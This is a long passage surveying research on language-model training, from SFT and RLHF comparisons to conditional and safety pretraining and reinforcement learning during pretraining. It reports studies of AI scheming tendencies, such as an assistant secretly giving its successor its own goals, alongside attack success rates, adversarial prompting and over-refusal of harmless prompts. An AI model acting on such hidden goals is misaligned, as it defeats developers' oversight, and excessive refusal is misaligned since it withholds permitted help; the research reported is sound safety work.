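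Because this task is simple, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which labels would change the network least while always being correct. These are the network's own predictions with the wrong answers filtered out. The network forgot even less after SFT on these labels than after reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a network that had been through reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. Both experiments used the ordinary imitation loss, so the choice of target answers made the difference.

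The researchers also tested the effects of fresh answers and negative examples separately. An on-policy method that trained the model only on its successful answers changed the model about as little as GRPO, which also uses failed ones. Methods that used a fixed set of answers changed it more, with or without negative examples. This result counts against another group's explanation that negative examples prevent forgetting. It doesn't conflict with the results of Tajwar and colleagues, who measured how well a model learns the new task, not what it forgets.

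These experiments used verifiable rewards, but results with human preferences were more mixed. Even with a KL penalty, RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores compared with GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues found that strengthening the penalty reduced the reward and never fully restored performance on the two reading tests they examined. Mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning worked better. Keeping the model close to the original on the training prompts may not be enough to protect skills that those prompts don't require.

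### How far chosen examples can go

If the choice of target answers matters so much, good enough examples might make reinforcement learning unnecessary. The best-known evidence is LIMA, a 2023 project in which Chunting Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a capable assistant through supervised training on about 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Chu and colleagues describe SFT in that project as a "format teacher", which shows the model how to present abilities it already has. InstructGPT's SFT model also supports this view, since 13,000 suitable demonstrations were more useful than a million unsuitable ones.

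Another approach is to have the model write its own examples. It samples many answers, a reward model or a checking program keeps the good ones, and SFT trains on those. This is closer to reinforcement learning than it sounds. If the reward is 1 for answers that pass and 0 for the rest, the policy gradient without a baseline is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = p\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \mid y \text{ passes}\right]$$

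where $p$ is the share of answers that pass. The right-hand side is the next-token gradient on the passing answers, multiplied by $p$. As long as the answers are fresh, filtering followed by SFT therefore pushes the policy in the same average direction as reinforcement learning. The methods drift apart when SFT makes many updates on the same batch, because the answers become stale.

Tajwar and colleagues cite a study in which SFT and contrastive training (which includes DPO) performed similarly when the same AI model produced both the answers and the preference labels. This fits their own finding that imitation works well when the starting model already tends to produce good answers.

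These experiments cast doubt on the need for a reinforcement learning algorithm once somebody has found the right answers to imitate. Finding those answers still takes judgement, whether people choose them, as they did for LIMA, or a filter selects them, and it can be harder than training on them. Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the ideal labels for even and odd digits, but for language models they would have to search for suitable answers, and reinforcement learning is one way to search.

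### Why take a detour through a reward model?

DPO and standard RLHF can learn from the same comparisons, but only RLHF uses them to train a separate reward model. This extra step can't add information about human preferences, yet RLHF has usually performed better in comparisons by universities, companies and open-source developers. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) investigate why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

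They begin by proving that in an idealised case the two methods give the same result. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the same functions as the policy, so that every reward it could learn is the log-probability of some policy. Training on the comparisons picks the best-fitting one, $r = \log \hat\pi$. The second stage then looks for the policy with the highest average reward plus entropy, which takes the place of the KL penalty in this simplified version. The best policy is proportional to $e^{r}$:

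$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\log \hat\pi(y' \mid x)}} = \hat\pi(y \mid x)$$

The denominator is 1 because probabilities sum to 1. Reinforcement learning therefore returns the same policy $\hat\pi$ that direct training on the comparisons would find. A similar proof with a reference model shows that RLHF is equivalent to DPO. Both proofs assume that training finds the exact optimum.

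Another of their results shows that on-policy text adds little when nothing judges its quality. A version of SPIN treats each human demonstration as the chosen answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one, whatever its quality. With a linear loss, the average update is the same as SFT's. The model's own answers contribute nothing to it because $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero over them, as with a baseline.

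To find where training departs from theory, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used the DPO loss in both the direct and the two-stage method, so that a difference between algorithms couldn't explain the result. They report evidence that several other explanations are incomplete, including closer regularisation to the starting model, an easier optimisation problem and the reward model's ability to learn from a wider range of data. They also doubt a traditional argument for on-policy training, that it teaches a model to recover from its own mistakes. A language model can't delete a token it has already written, so it may be unable to recover.

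They favour the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. A reward model might account for most choices between moon-landing answers with a fairly simple rule, such as preferring short sentences and familiar words. A policy that follows the rule has to produce suitable words at every position for every topic, which is much harder to learn directly from a limited set of comparisons. By learning the rule first, the two-stage method narrows the search to policies that do well under some simple rule. DPO has to find a good policy among all the policies that fit the comparisons, including many that fit them for complicated and accidental reasons.

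If this explanation is right, the detour should help less on tasks where writing a good answer is as easy as recognising one. Swamy and colleagues say this hypothesis has the least evidence against it, but that they can't conclusively rule out contributions from the others. It also covers only how efficiently a method uses its comparisons, not whether the method learns the right rule.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

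These comparisons bear on a long-running debate about whether post-training gives a model new abilities or only elicits those it already has.

Kirk and colleagues' best-of-16 result on summaries supports the view that preference training draws out abilities the model already has. The SFT model had already written summaries that GPT-4 rated above the RLHF model's, and the reward model only picked them out of 16 attempts. This selection shifts the distribution of answers by at most about 2.6 bits. InstructGPT is a more anecdotal example. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 what a list in a short program was for, it answered about half the time, but once replied with four multiple-choice options. InstructGPT answered such questions more reliably, although code made up only a tiny part of its fine-tuning data.

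Other results are harder to describe as elicitation. On instruction following, RLHF beat best-of-16, so it did more than select the best of a few existing answers. Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their model better at reading the cards in an image, even though the reward depended on the final sum. More SFT made the model worse at reading them. The model could already recognise some cards, so the improvement from reinforcement learning might still count as making an old ability more reliable.

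The answer also depends on how rare a behaviour must be to count as absent. Suppose a problem requires five separate steps, and the base model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 90 per cent, the model solves 59 per cent of the five-step problems. The base model could already perform each step some of the time, but a few dozen sampled answers would almost certainly not have included a full solution.

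## Putting judgements into the pretraining text

The experiments so far add judgements after pretraining. Developers could also have a program judge the pretraining text, so that the model learns from the judgements while it learns to predict the next token. The program might be a classifier trained on people's ratings, a set of rules or another language model. It can score billions of sentences without further help from people. As with a reward model, though, its scores contain no more information about what people want than the program got from its training.

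### What to do with bad text

If a forum thread about Apollo 11 contains the comment "The lander had legs, you idiot, not wheels," standard pretraining makes the model more likely to produce both the fact and the insult.

The simplest remedy is for developers to filter out the comment, or the whole thread, before training. The model then isn't trained to produce the insult, but it doesn't learn the fact either. If text is scarce, developers also have to repeat the remaining documents more often.

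Reweighting keeps the comment but gives it less weight in training. One version, reward-weighted regression, multiplies the loss on each segment $x$ by $e^{R(x)/\beta}$, where $R(x)$ is the segment's score and a smaller $\beta$ makes the score matter more. A harsher method, unlikelihood training, replaces the usual next-token loss on badly scored segments with one that lowers the probability of every token in them, so "the lander had legs" becomes less likely along with "you idiot".

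Developers can also leave the comment as it is and label it with a quality marker. They can have another language model rewrite it as something like "Some people think the lander had wheels, but it had legs." Or they can add documents that show or explain the behaviour they want and leave the rest of the text unchanged.

### Conditional training

Conditional training uses quality markers. A scorer rates each segment, such as a sentence or a line of code. The training program puts a "good" marker in front of the segment if its score reaches a threshold, and a "bad" marker if it doesn't. For a document with segments $x^1, \ldots, x^n$ and markers $c^1, \ldots, c^n$, the loss is

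$$L_{\text{cond}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\log \pi_\theta(c^i \mid c^{<i}, x^{<i}) + \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid c^{\le i}, x^{<i})\right]$$

The first term trains the model to predict the markers, and the second trains it to predict each segment given its marker. Both are ordinary next-token losses. To generate text, a program starts the text with the good marker and sets the probability of the bad marker to zero, so that the model can't switch to it.

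This lets the model learn from bad text without imitating it by default. The rude comment follows a bad marker, so training makes insults more likely after that marker. Most of what the model learns from the comment, such as grammar and the shape of the lander, also helps it predict polite text, and it uses the same parameters for both. The marker is mainly useful for predicting the rudeness, so the model tends to associate the two. But the separation may be imperfect. If a fact appeared only in rude comments, the model might associate that fact with the bad marker too.

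Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, uses Bayes' rule to describe what conditional training aims for:

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(x)\, p(\text{good} \mid x)}{p(\text{good})}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the distribution of the pretraining text and $p(\text{good} \mid x)$ is the probability that the scorer approves of $x$. Suppose one comment in ten is an insult, and the scorer mislabels 5 per cent of comments of either kind. The share of insults among the comments marked good is then

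$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.05}{0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 0.006$$

A model that learned this distribution perfectly would write insults 0.6 per cent of the time after a good marker, instead of 10 per cent. Lowering that rate further would require a more accurate scorer.

The formula has the same form as the one for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the pretraining text in place of the reference model and $\log p(\text{good} \mid x)$ in place of $r/\beta$. Unlike RLHF, conditional training can minimise the forward divergence, because the segments marked good are already samples from its target. In principle, it should therefore cover the variety of good text.

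Filtering out every badly scored segment would aim for much the same distribution. Markers may have an advantage because they let the model learn from the text that filtering would discard.

### The founding experiment

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared standard pretraining with filtering, conditional training, unlikelihood training and two kinds of reweighting. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal details such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the PEP 8 style guide. A toxic-comment classifier scored the text for the first task. For the other two, software counted personal details and style violations, so those tasks involved little that resembles a human preference.

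Each finished model generated 4,096 short samples without a prompt. The classifier gave the standard model's samples an average toxicity score of 0.0141 and the conditionally trained model's samples 0.0011, nearly 13 times lower. The score fell throughout training, with no clear sign of levelling off.

To estimate how much each method reduced general ability, the researchers measured how far the model's predictions diverged from GPT-3's (or, for code, from those of a similar model trained on programs). Conditional training was the only method that no other method beat on both measures at once in any of the three tasks. It was also slightly better than standard training at predicting the last word of a passage. On a test of writing working programs, it did worse than standard training, and filtering did better. The conditionally trained models used somewhat less varied words than the standard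 models, but none of the methods severely reduced variety.

Reweighting barely reduced the bad text. In the toxicity task, scores ran from −1 for certainly toxic to 0 for harmless, and Korbak and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1. By the published formula, a certainly toxic sentence still had a weight of $e^{-1}$, or 37 per cent of a harmless one's, so even a perfect fit to the reweighted text could reduce the share of such sentences by a factor of only about 2.7. A smaller $\beta$ would have lowered that weight, but they chose $\beta$ by trying several values, so a smaller one may have caused other problems. Still, the result doesn't show that reweighting must be weak.

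The researchers also had InstructGPT write prompts designed to provoke bad output, building on those that worked best over ten rounds. The most effective prompts against the standard model drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditionally trained model. Both models' scores were still rising after the tenth round, so the conditionally trained model was harder to provoke but not safe from a persistent attacker.

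The same classifier labelled the training text and scored the samples, which makes these results harder to interpret. If the classifier mislabels a certain kind of insult as acceptable, conditional training teaches the model to write such insults after the marker for good text, and the evaluation then counts them as successes.

### Was early feedback better than late feedback?

Korbak and colleagues also took standard models that had seen 50 or 90 per cent of the training text and trained them on the rest with one of the feedback methods. Conditional training from the start gave better scores than switching partway on all three tasks. For personal details, its score was 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for the best model switched at 50 per cent and 0.0023 for the best switched at 90 per cent.

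Models that switched later also saw less labelled text. The model trained with markers from the start saw ten times as much as those that switched at 90 per cent, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of starting early from that of more feedback. Switching to conditional training also adds two markers that the model has never seen, and scores got noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens after the switch, about a third of the shorter run.

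The more serious limit is that the comparison leaves out RLHF. All the late methods it includes trained on existing text with labels or weights. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left those runs out because the results weren't competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows that feedback throughout pretraining beat supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback, but not that it beats RLHF. A reinforcement learning run that worked well might have done as well as feedback throughout pretraining, and a 124-million-parameter model may be a poor starting point for such a run.

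### Filtering, labelling and rewriting

Filtering was almost as good as conditional training at keeping the model from writing toxic text or personal details, and slightly better at keeping it from writing badly styled code. But it reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks. These results make filtering look safe, though later work on harmful requests casts doubt on that.

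In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined most of the methods above to train models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) with both a language model and a classifier trained on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, and kept the higher score. They used Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite unsafe text in forms such as classroom lectures and conversations between parent and child, with explanations of why the subject was sensitive. For example, a web page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains this part of American history. They turned the most harmful text into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then turned those dialogues into articles about ethics.

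Maini and colleagues also inserted a warning tag at random places in unsafe text, at about 5 per cent of token positions. Korbak and colleagues get the model to write good text by starting the text with a marker for good text. Maini and colleagues instead run a search program while the model writes. It tracks several possible continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to be followed by the warning tag, according to the model's predictions.

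All the models then went through instruction training that included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards they nearly always refused such requests, whatever their pretraining. The differences appeared after further training on grade-school mathematics, which contains nothing harmful but tends to weaken earlier safety training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training.

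| Pretraining text | Successful harmful requests |
| --- | --- |
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With articles about ethics as well | 20.0% |
| Full method, with warning tags and search | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse than training on raw text did. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to unsafe text if it has never seen any. This is compatible with the earlier results because the two experiments measured different things. Korbak and colleagues mainly tested what a model writes unprompted, and a model that has read few insults will rarely write one unprompted. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise that the request is harmful, and filtering removes the examples it could learn this from.

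Maini and colleagues also argue that the tags must be present during pretraining. About 8 per cent of harmful requests succeeded when the tags were in the pretraining text, compared with about 30 per cent when they appeared only in instruction training. But the second model had standard pretraining, while the first model's result matches that of the full method, which also includes rewritten text and refusals. These could account for much of the difference.

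The safer models may also refuse too much. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals of harmless requests that merely sound harmful. But Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) report in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that the released model refused 33.2 per cent of harmless prompts, about twice as many as their own models. They trace much of the problem to the training after pretraining. When they gave the same base model their own instruction training, it refused 17.3 per cent, but more attacks succeeded.

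### Adding documents about good behaviour

Developers can influence a model by adding documents to its pretraining text, without labelling the existing text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether models learn how an AI system behaves from what they read about AI systems. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. One model's training included extra documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision and acts as its developers would want. These documents were written as news articles, research papers, science fiction and so on, and often explained why the system rejected the alternative.

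Tice and colleagues tested the models with 4,174 questions, which they wrote with the help of Claude Opus 4.5. Each question puts an AI assistant in a situation and offers two actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can either give it the goals in the official specification or secretly give it the assistant's own goals. The second choice is misaligned, meaning that it conflicts with what the developers intended.

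| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices | Misaligned choices on held-out questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The first column of results covers 2,671 questions, for each of which the researchers had generated almost 3,000 documents about similar situations. The fall from 45 to 9 per cent alone could mean that the model had learned the answers to the test. The held-out questions came from different sources and had no matching documents, so the fall from 40 to 6 per cent is better evidence that it had learned something more general. But the model chose between two written options in every question, and the researchers describe the results as measuring a tendency, not what a model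 would actually do.

Filtering helped here, unlike in the refusal experiments, but adding good examples helped much more. The advantage remained after SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with added text about aligned AI made the misaligned choice 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model.

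After the same post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, which is hard to fit into this account. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on more bad behaviour early on may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, a base model's tendencies don't reliably predict how the finished assistant will compare with others.

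The extra documents lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. The researchers could do only one training run for each condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### When to start

A method that works only from the first token is expensive to develop, because every change means pretraining a new model. Tice and colleagues found that adding the extra documents late gave most of the benefit. One model got them only in midtraining, roughly the last 10 per cent of training before SFT. Another got them only in an additional billion tokens at the very end, half of which were the extra documents. Before post-training, both changed even more than the model that got the documents throughout. After post-training, the model that got them throughout made the misaligned choice 13.2 per cent of the time. The one that got them at the very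 end made it 15.2 per cent of the time, although it had seen only about a tenth as many of the documents.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the timing of the methods from *Safety Pretraining*. They trained four 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Three models saw the rewritten text, refusals and warning tags starting after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of training, and only safe text before that. The fourth saw only safe text throughout.

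The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20 or 60 per cent produced the safest models before and after instruction training, while the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After further training on mathematics, the earlier starts did best. With the search that avoids warning tags, starting at 0 per cent was usually best. Sam and colleagues suggest that the search depends on the model strongly associating the tag with unsafe text, which longer training can build. In support of this, a simple classifier separated safe from unsafe text more accurately when it used the hidden states of models that had started early.

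Starting earlier also meant training on more of the rewritten text and refusals, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues point out that safety didn't rise steadily with quantity, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own. But the spread they report for ordinary sampling comes only from repeating the sampling, so a second pretraining run might have ranked the starting points differently.

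Minder and colleagues controlled for quantity and reached a different conclusion from Tice and colleagues. They inserted judgements into about 10 per cent of the pretraining documents. In each judgement, which averaged 53 tokens, an assistant guided by a written set of principles comments in the first person on what it has just read. One model saw these comments throughout pretraining, while another saw the same comments only in midtraining.

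With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, adding judgements from the start of pretraining reduced risky choices in dilemmas about AI by about 4 percentage points compared with adding them from midtraining. With 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the reduction was about 19 points. On a difficult test of the written principles, the advantage of starting early grew from about 7 points in the smaller run to 14 in the larger one. But starting in midtraining was at least as good for teaching models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

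The conflict with Tice and colleagues' results may come from differences in the added text. Their documents described AI systems facing the kind of decision posed in the test questions, so adding them late could teach the relevant behaviour directly. Minder and colleagues' comments were about ordinary web pages, and a model had to apply the principles in them to dilemmas they never mentioned. This generalisation might need more time or a wider range of contexts. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has tested both kinds of text in the same experiment.

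### How well the effects last

The main argument for putting judgements into pretraining is that they will survive any later training. Minder and colleagues' experiments support this only in part. When they trained their finished models further on chemistry texts, all the models gave worse answers to the dilemmas, but those that had seen the comments from the start still gave the best ones. Direct harmful requests succeeded much more often however the models had been pretrained, with the success rate rising from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. Mixing in safety examples, 5 per cent as many as the chemistry texts, brought the rate back to about 2 per cent for every model.

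The comments reduced risky choices only when the later SFT answers had the same first-person style and principles as the comments. With SFT answers from ordinary datasets, most of the advantage on the dilemmas disappeared.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested persistence in much larger models, with up to 110 billion parameters. In its fictional setting, the model chooses which of five ships to send on a trading run, and can either follow a charter of rules or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a base model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then gave it instruction training and 8,192 examples of the task in which the ship the charter required was always the one with the cheapest crew.

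When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then repeated the last stage after replacing 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. It could still recite the rules, and it said about as often as before that it preferred to follow them.

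Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a separate experiment with a 26-billion-parameter model, the charter documents raised the rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points when the last stage was SFT, but by only 8 when it was reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Tice and colleagues and Minder and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning after pretraining, so their results don't show whether the effects would survive it. Baines and colleagues added their documents only after ordinary pretraining, and judgements present from the start of pretraining might last longer.

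### Judging other people's text

The models these researchers pretrained from scratch have at most 6.9 billion parameters, and the evaluations rely mostly on classifiers, automated judges or multiple-choice questions. Scale could change the results in either direction. Minder and colleagues found that starting early had a larger advantage in the bigger run, but they tested only two model sizes and changed the amount of text along with the size.

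A more basic difference from RLHF is that the scorer judges text the model didn't write. It can mark an insult in a forum thread as bad, but, as with demonstrations, the model gets no direct correction for mistakes of its own that never appear in the text.

A quality marker also usually doesn't reflect how well a passage answers a user's request, because most web pages don't come with one. The Apollo answer would get a good marker for being accurate and polite, whether or not it suited the six-year-old who asked. To get judgements of the model's own text before post-training, developers would have to let it write continuations during pretraining and score those.

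## Generating and judging text during pretraining

During pretraining, a model can write its own continuations of documents and get a reward for the good ones. The reward can come from another model that judges the continuations, or from the document itself, which shows what really came next.

### Judging continuations

In *Self-Improving Pretraining* (2026), Tan, Dhuliawala and colleagues used a judge to train 1.4-billion-parameter models at Meta. Their program cuts each document into 128-token chunks. The current chunk is called the suffix, and the text before it is the prefix. In the forum thread about Apollo 11, the prefix might contain several insults and the suffix might be the next reply.

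The program can then gather three kinds of candidate for the next 128 tokens: the original suffix, a rewrite of it by a post-trained model, and rollouts from the model in training. The insults remain in the prefix, so the model practises replying civilly in an uncivil conversation. Rewriting the whole document would remove that practice.

A post-trained model judges the candidates. For quality, it compares them two at a time, and each candidate's score is the share of comparisons it wins. For safety, it classifies each candidate individually as safe or unsafe. For factuality, it checks each candidate against the original suffix and its own knowledge, and scores it 1 if it has no false statements, 0.5 if it may have one, and 0 if it definitely has one. In safety and factuality training, the program combines these scores with the quality score.

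The update can use online DPO, with the highest-scoring candidate as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. A simpler version applies the ordinary next-token loss to the best candidate and ignores the rest. Early in training, the original suffix or the rewrite tends to score highest. As the model improves, its own rollouts score highest more often.

### Continuing from an existing model

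In the main experiments, the researchers took a pretrained Llama 2 model and trained it for another 2,000 steps with online DPO and 16 rollouts per prefix. They did a separate run for each goal.

| Goal and measure | Starting model | More next-token training | Self-improving pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality (win rate against the starting model) | 50.0% | 49.0% | 86.3% |
| Factuality (average score) | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |
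| Safety (average score) | 76.9 | 75.5 | 91.1 |

Factuality rose by 36.2 per cent and safety by 18.5 per cent relative to the starting model. Compared with the models that had more next-token training, the gains were 30.9 per cent for factuality and 20.7 per cent for safety.

None of these three runs used rewrites. When Tan and colleagues added them to the safety run, its safety score fell slightly, to 88.9. Negative examples seem to have mattered more. Given one rollout and one rewrite, training on only the better one gave a win rate of 49.0 per cent on ordinary prefixes, while online DPO, which also uses the worse one as a negative example, gave 60.2 per cent. The difference was much larger on unsafe prefixes, where DPO raised the win rate from 51.8 to 87.2 per cent. However, DPO's safety score was slightly lower, at 81.9 compared with 85.0.

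The safety score means little without the quality score. One model that trained on its own rollouts with no judge collapsed into writing meaningless strings of words and symbols. It scored 99.5 for safety but won only 2 per cent of the quality comparisons.

### Starting from scratch

In other runs, the researchers reset the weights and trained for 21,000 steps, using the next-token loss on the best candidate and at most one rollout per prefix. The win rates are again against the original Llama model.

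| Training target | Win rate, ordinary prefixes | Win rate, unsafe prefixes | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original suffix | 1.3% | 2.4% | 85.2 |
| Rewrite | 1.6% | 2.4% | 96.7 |
| Better of suffix and rewrite | 5.3% | 25.8% | 96.4 |
| Better of rollout and rewrite | 32.4% | 12.1% | 97.5 |

The last model scores 14.4 per cent higher on safety than the first, but training on rewrites alone produced nearly all of that gain. Judging the model's own rollouts mainly improved quality.

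Even the best of these models lost to the original Llama about two-thirds of the time. If the batches were the same size as in the continued runs, 21,000 steps covered only about 690 million suffix tokens, while a modern pretraining run covers trillions. The experiment shows that the method can work starting from random weights, but not how it would compare over a full pretraining run.

### The same judge in training and evaluation

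GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged quality in both training and evaluation, with the same prompt, so the 86.3 per cent win rate could partly reflect that judge's preferences. To test this, the researchers trained another model with a fine-tuned Llama judge and had GPT-OSS-120B evaluate it. With eight rollouts, this model won 72.1 per cent of comparisons, against 84.3 per cent for a model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, so most of the improvement remained when the training and evaluation judges differed. The remaining gap may partly reflect a real difference in quality, because the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B also did better on standard tests that don't involve a judge (51.1 against 49.6, from a starting score of 47.6).

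In one of the factuality tests, the researchers reused GPT-OSS-120B and the same prompt to score continuations of web text. The score rose from 36.6 to 63.5. Scores on the two versions of TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, rose less, from 22.4 to 27.7 and from 35.9 to 42.5. Some of the larger gain may come from the model having been trained with the same judge, and some from its practice at continuing web text.

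The safety run separated the training and evaluation judges most cleanly, using the fine-tuned Llama model for training and GPT-OSS-120B for evaluation. Here too, the gain was largest on the kind of text used in training. The score rose from 68.0 to 93.4 on continuations of unsafe web text, but only from 39.5 to 49.0 on a set of direct harmful requests.

### What the judging costs

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slower than next-token training. With 16 rollouts, the model writes 2,048 tokens for every 128-token suffix, and comparing every pair of rollouts takes 120 judgements. Training a 1.4-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps, with 256 prefixes per step, therefore takes about 61 million judgements by a model with about 120 billion parameters.

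Comparing every rollout with a single fixed candidate needs far fewer judgements, but when the researchers tried this in safety training, the win rate on ordinary prefixes fell from 73.6 to 59.6 per cent. They argue that the extra computation will become worthwhile as developers run out of new text and have spare computing power. But the main results don't compare the methods at equal computation.

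### Rewarding thoughts that help prediction

NVIDIA's RLP (reinforcement learning pretraining) needs no judge, because the reward comes from the document. As Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, describe it, the model writes a thought, which is a passage of reasoning, before it predicts the next token. The reward is the amount by which the thought raises the log-probability of the token that really comes next:

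$$r(c) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, c)}{\bar{\pi}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $c$ is the thought, $y_t$ the actual token and $y_{<t}$ the text before it. The baseline $\bar{\pi}$ is a slowly updated copy of the model, and it predicts the same token without seeing $c$.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues give the example of a passage on how plants make food. The model writes a thought that the process uses energy from the sun, and the next token is "sunlight". If the baseline gave "sunlight" a probability of 0.2 and the thought raised it to 0.6, the reward would be log 3, or 1.1 nats. Averaged over the true distribution of next tokens, the reward equals how much the thought reduces next-token loss.

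After each update, the baseline's parameters move 0.1 per cent of the way towards the model's. A frozen baseline would become a poor comparison as the model changed, and one that always matched the model would push the rewards towards zero.

As in GRPO, the program samples several thoughts for each token and reinforces the better ones, even if they all make the prediction worse. In NVIDIA's worked example, four equally likely thoughts have rewards of −0.8, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3, and get advantages of −0.33, −0.07, 0.07 and 0.33. One update raises the average reward from −0.55 to −0.53 by making the less harmful thoughts more likely.

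The reward is dense in that the program could compute a graded score at every position, but in the experiments it trained on only one randomly chosen token per document. By default, it generated 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each for that token. Raising the limit on thought length from 64 to 2,048 tokens increased the trained model's average score on maths and science tests from 11.5 to 42.2 per cent.

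Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to Qwen3-1.7B-Base using a billion tokens of pretraining text, and the model's average score rose from 30.3 to 36.0 per cent. Next-token training on the same text gave 30.9 per cent but used much less computation. For a fairer comparison, they roughly matched the computation by using 170 million tokens for RLP and 6 billion for next-token training. RLP then gave 43.4 per cent and next-token training gave 38.0 per cent, though these averages weight the tests differently from the earlier ones.

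They also applied RLP to a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model that had already trained on 19.8 trillion tokens, using 250 million more. It averaged 61.3 per cent, compared with 42.8 for the same model after ordinary training on 20 trillion tokens. After both versions received identical SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, they scored 68.1 and 65.3, so RLP's lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. Part of RLP's advantage survived post-training, but post-training would have supplied most of what RLP added to this model anyway.

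### Guessing the next token exactly

Reinforcement Pre-Training, an earlier method from Microsoft, has a stricter reward. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests a version in which the model reasons and then gives a final guess at how the text continues. The reward is 1 if the guess exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise.

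"Reinforcement Pre-Training" describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on solutions to competition mathematics problems, using a smaller model to skip tokens that were easy to predict. On the easiest of three sets of held-out tokens, accuracy after reasoning rose from 3.3 to 45.1 per cent. Most of that rise came from learning the unfamiliar task of reasoning before predicting a token, since the original model already got 41.6 per cent right when it predicted the token directly. On the hardest tokens, the original model got 20.4 per cent right by direct prediction, and the trained model got 23.8 per cent right after reasoning.

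Training also helped with later reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the model reached 58.3 per cent, compared with 52.7 for the original. But the main run had only 1,000 steps with 256 contexts each, or about 256,000 target tokens, which is fewer than a single batch in ordinary pretraining can contain.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared RLP with Reinforcement Pre-Training on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using the same amount of computation for each. RLP scored 46.0 per cent on mathematics and 38.8 per cent on science, against 36.7 and 34.4 per cent for Reinforcement Pre-Training. The result is plausible because an exact-match reward gives no credit for a thought that raises the right token's probability from 1 to 30 per cent if the model still predicts a different token. However, NVIDIA ran both methods in this comparison.

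Other researchers have criticised rewards for predicting tokens. *LoopRPT* (2026) describes the feedback as sparse and dominated by easy tokens. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) objects that ordinary text has many valid continuations. If a children's book contains the sentence "People built a special rocket", a model that guesses "spaceship" after "special" gets no reward, although the sentence would be just as good.

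*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) partly avoids this problem by having the model predict a whole phrase or sentence and rewarding it for matching the meaning of the original. But this method again needs a judge, a trained reward model that decides whether the two texts mean the same thing.

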